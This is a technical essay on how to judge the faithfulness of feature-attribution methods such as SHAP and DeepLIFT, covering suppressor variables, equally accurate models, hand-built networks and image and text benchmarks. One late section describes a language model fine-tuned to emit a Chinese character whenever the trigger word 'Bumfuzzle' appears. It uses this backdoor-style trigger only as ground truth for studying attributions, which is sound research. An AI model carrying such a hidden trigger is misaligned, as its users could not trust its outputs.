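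*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) described the debate as ongoing, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial and computes both versions for a model of income. The term "interventional" can also be confusing. Chen and colleagues use it for the marginal version, but in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) it means drawing the missing values according to the causal structure of the data.

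Some of the disagreement is about facts we can check. We can test whether the model uses $x_2$ by changing $x_2$ alone and rerunning the model, and whether $x_2$ could stand in for $x_1$ by measuring how well it predicts $x_1$. For $f = x_1$, both sides would accept that the model does not use $x_2$ and that $x_2$ is a good proxy for $x_1$. They disagree about whether a proxy should share the credit, which depends on what the user wants to know.

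### A suppressor variable

In the last example, the model did not use $x_2$, although $x_2$ was informative about the output. The reverse can also happen. Suppose we want to predict $z$, which is either −1 or 1 with equal probability, from two measurements:

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Here $d$ is a zero-mean disturbance independent of $z$. The best model is $f = x_1 - x_2$, which removes the disturbance and recovers $z$ exactly. On its own, $x_2$ contains no information about $z$. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable because it suppresses noise in another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model may need a patient's age to determine whether their blood pressure is unusual.

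If $z = 1$ and $d = 2$, the inputs are (3, 2) and the output is 1. Marginal SHAP and zero-baseline DeepLIFT both give (3, −2). With $d = 100$ they would give (101, −100), although the target and the output would still be 1.

Conditional SHAP also gives $x_2$ some credit. If $d$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the average of $z$ given $x_1 = 3$ is $\tanh(3/4) \approx 0.64$. Knowing only $x_2$ leaves the average at 0, and knowing both inputs gives 1. The conditional scores are therefore

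$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.64) + \tfrac12(1 - 0) = 0.82, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.64) = 0.18$$

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) consider any nonzero score for $x_2$ an error. They propose that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target, because people who hear that a feature is important tend to assume such an association. A doctor might reject a good model because it appears to rely on something unrelated to the disease, or a researcher might mistake a suppressor for a new risk factor. Wilming and colleagues derive formulas for a more general version of the example and show that marginal SHAP, conditional SHAP, LIME and several other methods fail this requirement.

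In one of their cases, the suppressor $x_2$ has more than twice the weight of $x_1$, and they warn that users could take $x_2$ to be twice as important. This ranking would not usually carry over to SHAP, which multiplies each weight by the input's distance from its mean. In that case $x_2$ varies much less than $x_1$, so the typical size of its marginal SHAP score is about 0.35, compared with 0.62 for $x_1$.

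In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) tested sixteen attribution methods, including a version of SHAP, on trained networks. The images were 64 by 64 pixels and showed T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds. In some images the noise was smoothed, so that background pixels carried information about the noise on top of the shapes and could act as suppressors. Popular methods often did no better at finding the shapes than random scores or simple edge detectors. But the test counts all credit outside the shapes as false, so it can't measure how much of that credit went to pixels that the networks used to remove noise.

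### Whether scoring a suppressor is an error

The obvious reply is that the model does use $x_2$. Raising $x_2$ by 1 while keeping $x_1$ fixed lowers the output by 1. The model is always right with $x_2$, but without it, the best method would be to guess $z$ from the sign of $x_1$, which would be right only 69% of the time when $d$ has a standard deviation of 2. If faithfulness means accuracy about what the model computes, a score of zero for $x_2$ would be unfaithful.

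Haufe and colleagues accept that removing $x_2$ makes the predictions worse, so its score would pass common tests of faithfulness. They see this as a flaw in the tests and question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. The output of $x_1 - x_2$ is always $z$, which is statistically independent of $x_2$. If the disturbance changed in the real world, both inputs would change together and the output would stay the same.

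Both arguments are correct, and Janzing and colleagues' distinction between real features and program inputs explains why. The output changes if we change the number entered for $x_2$, but not if we change the real disturbance.

Haufe and colleagues give a hiring example in which the difference matters. Suppose $x_1$ is a test result that unfairly favours one group, and $x_2$ records the size of that advantage. In a model that subtracts $x_2$, group membership gets a large score because the model uses it to remove the bias. A regulator who took the score as evidence of discrimination would be mistaking the correction for the bias itself.

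One way to give suppressors a score of zero is to measure how each input varies with the target or the output. In our example, the covariance with the output is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. But measuring inputs one at a time fails when they matter only in combination. In XOR with equally likely inputs, neither input alone is associated with the target, although together they determine it. Taken literally, the requirement that important features be associated with the target would make both inputs unimportant.

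Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, try to solve this with causal knowledge. They describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The measured glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten in grams, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes, which 15% of patients do. But at a glucose level of 125, the probability of diabetes is about 96% if the patient ate 20 grams and only 3% if the patient ate 60 grams, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. Conditional SHAP therefore gives a large breakfast a negative score, as if it protected against diabetes.

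The cc-Shapley method keeps the Shapley weights but treats the other features as if someone had set their values directly. When it scores breakfast in the context of glucose, the glucose level therefore no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes. Knowing the breakfast then doesn't help predict diabetes, so breakfast gets a score of zero. XOR inputs can still get credit because each one affects the target.

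This solution needs a causal graph, which is rarely available, and new models for every set of features. It also loses completeness, since the cc-Shapley scores for our suppressor at (3, 2) are (0.82, 0), which no longer add up to the output of 1. The method measures the information that features carry about the target, so it does not fully account for how a given model used them.

We can again settle the factual questions separately. Changing $x_2$ alone shows that the model uses it, retraining without it shows how much it helps, and comparing it with the target shows that it is uninformative on its own. We would need an experiment or outside causal knowledge to find out whether it causes the target or only the measurement. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says that the practical effect of suppressors is hard to estimate and may vary a lot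 between fields, so it recommends simulations with realistic data from the field in question.

Whether $x_2$ should score zero then depends on the task. A developer deciding which inputs to keep needs to know that the model relies on $x_2$, which marginal SHAP or DeepLIFT would show. But a medical researcher looking for signs of a disease needs to know that $x_2$ is unrelated to it, and neither method can show that.

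## Whether a trained network has learned the function it is tested on

We could check the scores for $x_1 - x_2$ because we had the formula, but we don't have one for a trained network. If a network trained on data from a known rule learns another way to get the same answers, a faithful attribution will fail a test based on that rule.

### Full accuracy from some of the inputs

Suppose the rule is $x_1 + x_2$ and the two inputs are always equal in the training data. A network that computes either $2x_1$ or $2x_2$ also fits the data perfectly. At (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, the correct scores are (1, 1) for $x_1 + x_2$, (2, 0) for $2x_1$ and (0, 2) for $2x_2$. If the test uses (1, 1) as its ground truth, a method that describes either network perfectly has a mean squared error of 1.

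Statisticians call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect. It can occur even when the inputs aren't identical. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers two inputs that we could swap without changing the distribution of the data. Swapping them inside a trained network gives another network that is just as accurate but relies on the other input. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to different accurate models and finds that the features it identifies as important differ between them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, add that comparing explanations with an ideal ground truth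 hides the differences between these models, which a user needs to see to choose between them.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem by training a network on only two images, one per class. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge, and the other had a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. They intended the network to use both objects to classify each image, and it reached 100% accuracy. They then split each image into two, one with the central object and one with the edge object. The network still classified the edge objects with 100% accuracy, but its accuracy on the central objects was 50%, no better than guessing.

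Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the network completely ignored the central objects is a little too strong. There were only two central objects, so 50% accuracy means the network classified one of them correctly, and a central object could still have changed the output without changing the class. But the edge objects were clearly enough for the network, so a test that required equal credit for both objects could have penalised a faithful method.

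### A hand-built network that counts colours

Zhang and colleagues' answer was to set the weights by hand, as Lee and colleagues later did for XAI-Units, but for images. Their main network identifies which of four colours covers the most pixels. It starts with a small circuit that detects whether a whole number $x$ is greater than $i$:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x - i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - i - 1)\bigr)$$

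For $i = 4$, this gives 0 at $x = 4$ and 1 at $x = 5$ or above. Subtracting $I_{>5}$ from $I_{>4}$ leaves a unit $I_5$ that is 1 only when $x$ is exactly 5. A pixel's colour consists of three such numbers, for red, green and blue, so the network recognises a colour $(R, G, B)$ with

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\bigr)$$

which is 1 if all three numbers match and 0 otherwise. Convolutional layers add up the matches for each colour, and a softmax turns the four totals into probabilities.

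Each image has four coloured patches on a dark grey background, (20, 20, 20). The ground truth is +1 for every pixel of the winning colour, −1 for every pixel of the other three colours, and 0 for the background. Zhang and colleagues compared each method's scores with the ground truth using a version of F1 adapted for continuous scores, with 0.5 as the pass mark.

DeepSHAP passed when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, because it assigned most of the credit to the coloured pixels. It failed when they looked at positive or negative scores separately, because adjacent pixels of the same colour got scores of opposite sign. They saw a similar mixture of signs on photographs with VGG16, a trained image classifier, and concluded that DeepSHAP can locate relevant features but can't tell whether those features raise or lower the output.

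The all-black baseline that Zhang and colleagues used for DeepSHAP may be part of the cause. They deliberately built the network to behave unpredictably on colours it was not designed for, including black. Suppose a black pixel at some position adds 3 to the total for the winning colour. Replacing it with a pixel of the winning colour, which adds 1, lowers that total by 2. A negative score would then be correct relative to black, even though the pixel adds to the total for the network's answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because it would also give the background nonzero scores, which DeepSHAP mostly avoided. Zhang and colleagues also applied DeepSHAP to the output after the softmax, which Shrikumar and colleagues advise against. We would need a run with the grey baseline and the totals before the softmax to know how much of the mixture comes from DeepSHAP itself.

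Integrated gradients failed with the black baseline and passed with the grey one, although the two colours look almost the same to a person. Occlusion also needed the grey baseline to pass. LIME passed or failed depending on the algorithm that divided the image into regions.

A simpler network in the same paper counts white pixels on a black background and returns the remainder after division by 30. Black is the right baseline here, and DeepSHAP and integrated gradients gave nearly perfect results on almost all images. With 100 white pixels, the output is 10, and since the pixels are interchangeable, each has an exact SHAP score of 0.1. An image with 90 white pixels is an exception. Its output is 0, so every exact score is 0, but the ground truth still counts all 90 pixels as relevant because changing any one of them changes the output. So even if we know every weight in a network, and therefore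 which function it computes, we may not know which scores are correct.

Researchers can also use the hand-built network to check the proxies they rely on when they have no ground truth. One proxy, insertion, adds pixels to a blank image in order of their scores and records how fast the output rises. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight methods by insertion and by agreement with the ground truth. The correlation between the rankings was 0.42 when unfamiliar colours had no effect on the network's output and 0.02 when their effect was unpredictable. Real networks react unpredictably to unfamiliar inputs, so the lower figure is probably more relevant, though both are imprecise because they are based on only eight methods.

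### Labels that leave the network no choice

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) still trained the network but changed the data. They took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels by coin flip, so that nothing in the original photographs could predict the label. They then altered every image with a positive label by adding a watermark, blurring the edges, dimming the centre, shifting the hue of a stripe or adding noise to a stripe. A network that doesn't use the alteration has an expected accuracy of 50%, and its chance of getting at least 95% of 200 test images right is less than 1 in $10^{43}$. A network that reaches that accuracy must therefore be using the alteration.

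Of 100 networks trained this way, 70% exceeded 95% accuracy. For these networks, nearly all of the credit should fall in the region where the alteration can appear. None of the five methods consistently placed it there. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the credit in that region, compared with the 40% expected from random scores because the region covered 40% of the image.

That result applies only to GradientSHAP, an approximation of SHAP that averages slopes at points between the example and a background set. The appendix to *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), the preprint of the same paper, specifies this method. Zhou and colleagues did not test exact SHAP or DeepLIFT.

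Even exact scores might have fallen short of 100%, because accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold the output falls. Consider a network whose output before the sigmoid is

$$10\,w - 5 + 0.004\sum_{i=1}^{1000} u_i$$

where $w$ is 1 if the watermark is present and 0 if it isn't, and each $u_i$ is another pixel with a value of 1 or −1. The other pixels can shift the output by at most 4, so they never change the decision, and the network is always right. With a baseline of zero, the exact scores are 10 for the watermark and 0.004 in size for each other pixel. Zhou and colleagues add up absolute scores, so the watermark's share is 10/14, or 71%. A share of 69% could therefore come from an unfaithful method or from a network with many small, harmless dependencies.

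In another experiment, they kept some of the original labels, so that the bird was informative too. If 80% of the labels are right, the bird alone allows an accuracy of 0.8, the alteration alone allows 1, both allow 1 and neither allows 0.5. The Shapley values for accuracy are then

$$\tfrac12(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.35 \quad\text{for the alteration}, \qquad \tfrac12(0.3 + 0) = 0.15 \quad\text{for the bird}$$

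so the alteration should get at least 70% of the credit, and more if the network makes less use of the bird. SHAP followed this pattern for watermarks but not for the other alterations. This comparison is looser than the coin-flip test, because SHAP divides up a single output and not the network's accuracy.

SHAP also detected large watermarks better than small ones, and detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A missing watermark is just as informative to the network, but there is nothing in the image to highlight. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining the real model, in which developers train a model that is certain to use a known feature and check that their method finds it.

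*Feature salience*, a newer study by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), suggests that the dry run needs a control. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs with a watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, on half of each, or on none. The network from the first setting clearly used the watermark, because its AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer depended on the animal. All five methods, including Gradient SHAP and integrated gradients, gave the watermark a lot of credit, but they did so for the other networks too, even those that had never seen a watermark in training. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the watermark's relative importance, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%.

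If we had only looked at the first network, we would have counted all five methods as successful. Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores follow whatever stands out in an image. The scores may still be right about the output, because the networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on watermarked images, so the watermark did affect them. The methods also attributed much less to the watermark when the researchers encoded bright pixels as low numbers, as we would expect from methods that multiply by the distance from a baseline of zero. The failure matters most to someone who uses attributions to find out what a network has learned, since a high score on a watermark was almost no evidence that the network had learned to rely on it.

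### The same tests before and after training

XAI-Units allows a direct comparison, because Lee and colleagues also trained a network on each of their tabular datasets. It had three hidden layers of 100 ReLU units. The mean squared errors on the hand-built and trained networks were:

| Test | DeepLIFT | Shapley sampling | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting inputs | 0.175 → 0.061 | 0.055 → 0.068 | 0.470 → 0.574 |
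| Interacting inputs | 0.000 → 0.089 | 0.073 → 0.074 | 0.128 → 0.131 |
| Boolean AND | 0.000 → 0.045 | 0.010 → 0.045 | 0.355 → 0.187 |
| Boolean OR | 0.000 → 0.033 | 0.010 → 0.034 | 0.352 → 0.180 |

Most errors rose, as we would expect if the networks had not learned the rules exactly. But DeepLIFT's error on conflicting inputs fell by about two thirds, as did that of integrated gradients. Lee and colleagues speculate that a trained network spreads a conflict over many units, so the switch no longer blocks all the credit by turning off a single unit.

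The arrangement of the units can have the same effect without any spreading. For inputs $x$ between 0 and 2 and a switch $c$ of 0 or 1, these two networks both compute $(1 - c)\,x$:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10c) \qquad\text{and}\qquad x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 2c - 2)$$

Nothing in training favors the first network over the second, but Rescale can score them differently. At (2, 1) with a baseline of zero, it gives (0, 0) on the first network, as we saw. On the second, the sum inside the ReLU rises from −2 to 2 and the ReLU's output from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is 1/2. The input's score is therefore $2 - 2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$ and the switch's is $-2 \times \tfrac12 = -1$. These are the exact SHAP scores, although the second network also has only one ReLU.

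Shapley sampling helps to separate the two possible causes of the change because it uses only the network's outputs, so its error can change after training only if the function changed or the sampling varied. On conflicting and interacting inputs its error barely changed, so the large changes for DeepLIFT probably came from the structure of the networks, including the loss of its perfect result on interacting inputs. After training, DeepLIFT's error was close to Shapley sampling's on all four tests, with differences well within the variation between trials. Someone choosing between the two methods based on the hand-built results would have expected a much bigger difference in practice.

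The trained networks made errors, which limits what we can conclude from the remaining figures. On conflicting inputs, their predictions had a mean squared error of 0.160. If the data followed the benchmark's default settings, with uniform weights, the output variance was about 1.67 and the networks explained roughly 90% of it.

A network can have a tiny prediction error on Boolean AND without having learned the function. If true and false are equally common, all ten inputs are true in only 1 of 1,024 examples, so a network that always answers "false" would have a mean squared error of 0.004. The trained networks did better, averaging 0.001. But the scores for a false output are measured from the all-true input, which would appear only two or three times in 2,600 training examples. This may be why Shapley sampling's error rose from 0.010 to 0.045 on networks that predicted almost perfectly.

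### What a failure on a hand-built network proves

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that performance on hand-built networks may not represent real-world performance, but argue that conflicts and interactions also occur in real applications.

Zhang and colleagues reply more formally, calling a method faithful for a class of models if its faithfulness is above some threshold for every model in the class. A single failure is therefore enough to disprove faithfulness for the class, which no number of successful tests can prove. Their hand-built networks use the same kinds of layers as ordinary image classifiers, and one has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. They argue that this network therefore belongs to the class for which people recommend these methods. A method that fails on it can also be unreliable on other networks.

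The argument is valid, but it disproves only a guarantee. Users mostly want to know how often a method fails on networks like theirs, and for the conflicting inputs, failure on the hand-built network overstated the problem. Whether a failure carries over to trained networks depends on its cause. Rescale's (0, 0) depends on how the network arranges its units, so it carries over only to networks with a similar arrangement. These may be common, since Dejl and colleagues found conflicts in about half the units of their trained networks. Exact SHAP's limitations depend only on the function, so if a trained network computes XOR, its exact scores will have all the properties we found for XOR, whatever its weights. Results that follow from completeness alone, such as Bilodeau's examples with one input, also hold whatever the weights.

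A passing result is harder to interpret for the same reason. DeepLIFT had no error on four of Lee and colleagues' hand-built networks that compute nonlinear functions, but some error on all four trained ones.

### Image tasks with simple and complex rules

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tried to combine the advantages of both approaches by training networks and then checking what they had learned. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses 64-by-64-pixel images that may contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. Each of the twelve possible combinations is called a bucket. Kim and colleagues label the images according to a rule, train a network, and measure its accuracy on new images from each bucket. A network that relied on the wrong object would fail in at least one bucket. Accuracy was 100% in most buckets and never below 90%.

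Two of the seven rules were simple and depended on one object, such as "answer 1 if the large box is present". A method succeeded in a bucket if it gave more than half of its credit to the relevant objects. Most methods did reasonably well on the simple rules, but only DeepLIFT with Rescale succeeded in every bucket that had both relevant and irrelevant objects. All methods gave the relevant object less credit as the number of irrelevant objects increased.

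The other five rules involved several objects, and every method did worse on them. DeepLIFT's average share barely reached one half, and DeepSHAP, which had done fairly well on the simple rules, fell further. Almost no method succeeded in all the buckets of any complex rule. The trend was the same with two larger network designs, AlexNet and VGG16.

Part of this drop may come from the ground truth. One of the complex rules is:

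| | Small box present | Small box absent |
|---|---|---|
| Large box present | 1 | 0 |
| Large box absent | 0 for A, 1 for B | 0 for A, 1 for B |

Take an image with the large box and the letter B but no small box. The answer is 0, and it stays 0 if we remove the letter, so Kim and colleagues count only the large box as relevant. Thirteen of the fifteen methods and variants did worst in this bucket. But if we remove the large box, the letter determines the answer. Treat the two objects as features and write $u$ for the network's output on a blank image. The large box alone gives 0, the letter alone gives 1 and both give 0, so the exact SHAP scores are

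$$\phi_{\text{box}} = \tfrac12(0 - u) + \tfrac12(0 - 1) = -\tfrac{1+u}{2}, \qquad \phi_{\text{letter}} = \tfrac12(1 - u) + \tfrac12(0 - 0) = \tfrac{1-u}{2}$$

With $u = 0$, the letter gets half of the credit in absolute terms, and with $u = 0.5$ it gets a quarter. Exact SHAP could therefore fail this test even when calculated correctly. The rule doesn't define an answer for a blank image and the training data contained no blank images, so $u$ could take any value. As with Marques-Silva's two-input table, the methods and the test differ in whether they count an input as relevant when it would have mattered under other circumstances.

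This objection does not apply to the simple rules, where no method should credit an irrelevant object. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's score on its worst bucket fell far below one half, even on those rules. They suggest treating results on SMERF as a rough, optimistic upper bound on performance in more realistic settings.

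Lee and colleagues' image tests show why attributions are harder to judge in larger networks. On a convolutional network trained on images with uninformative backgrounds, DeepLIFT assigned 94% of its credit to the shape that defined the class. The share fell to 71% on a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of an image at any layer. They think the transformer may really have attended to the background. DeepLIFT may also be worse at explaining transformers, and without a check like SMERF's, the 71% figure can't show which explanation is right.

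### From a trigger word to features inside a language model

For text, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to answer with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". In such a prompt, the trigger word should get all the credit for that character. They trained a moderate version, which kept the original model's ability to solve maths problems, and an aggressive version, whose accuracy on those problems fell from about 50% to 8%. Their measure is roughly the trigger's share of the positive credit:

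| Method | Moderate version | Aggressive version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one word or word piece at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The test did not include DeepLIFT. If the aggressive version computed a pure trigger function, whose output depends only on whether the word is present, exact SHAP would give the word a share of 1, since no other word would have an effect in any order. Shapley sampling's 0.669 must therefore reflect sampling error or a model that is not a pure trigger function. The second explanation is quite likely, because Shapley sampling runs the model on prompts with most of the words blanked out, which are nothing like the fine-tuning prompts, while removing one word at a time leaves the rest of the prompt intact.

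The low figures for the moderate version are harder to explain as errors in the methods, because all five produced them. Other words probably affect the Chinese character's probability even when it remains the most likely answer. This difference between a network's decision and its output also affected the watermark test.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used SHAP to score features from inside GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of 32,768 features, most of them zero at any one time. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. One probe was linear, and the other was a small neural network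 that took 116 of the features as inputs.

They computed SHAP scores for the probes, exactly for the linear one and with the SHAP library's DeepExplainer for the network. To measure each feature's actual effect, they increased it inside GPT-2 and recorded how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The rank correlations across the 116 features were:

| | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
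|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 (not significant) |
| SHAP, network probe | 0.279 | −0.157 (not significant) |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 (not significant) | 0.410 |

SHAP scores were weakly related to the size of a feature's effect and unrelated to its direction. Integrated gradients gave similar results, and its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with SHAP's on the network probe. Agreement between the two methods therefore did not show that either matched the effects in GPT-2.

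The missing direction is less surprising than it looks. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed scores over 2,000 reviews. For a linear probe with weight $w_j$, that average is

$$w_j\,\bigl(\text{mean of feature } j \text{ in the 2,000 reviews} - \text{its mean in the background set}\bigr)$$

Both samples came from the same collection of reviews, so the two means differ only by chance. With a weight of 2, a mean of 0.52 and a background mean of 0.50, the average score is 0.04. If the 100 background reviews had a mean of 0.53 instead, it would be −0.02. The sign of the average score is therefore close to random, whatever the feature does, while the sign of the weight stays the same. This made a lack of correlation with direction almost guaranteed for the linear probe, and probably likely for the network too. Scores for single reviews avoid this problem. Among the features active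 in a review, these scores had a positive but weak correlation with the direction of the effect, at 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the network.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested SHAP on edits with a known meaning. When they added a phrase such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, SHAP distinguished the features that had changed from randomly chosen ones with an AUROC of 0.79. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the AUROC was 0.52, close to guessing. Zhou and colleagues had found the same difficulty with missing watermarks. A simple explanation here is the baseline. The features are zero about 87% of the time, so a feature switched off by a deletion is close to its typical value and gets a score close to zero.

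The weak correlations are also little evidence about whether SHAP was faithful to the probes. We know it was faithful to the linear probe, because its scores there follow from the formula. But the correlations compare scores that describe the probe with effects that come from GPT-2. The probe learned to predict the sentiment of reviews from GPT-2's activity, and nothing in its training required it to rely on the features that GPT-2 uses to choose between "wonderful" and "awful".
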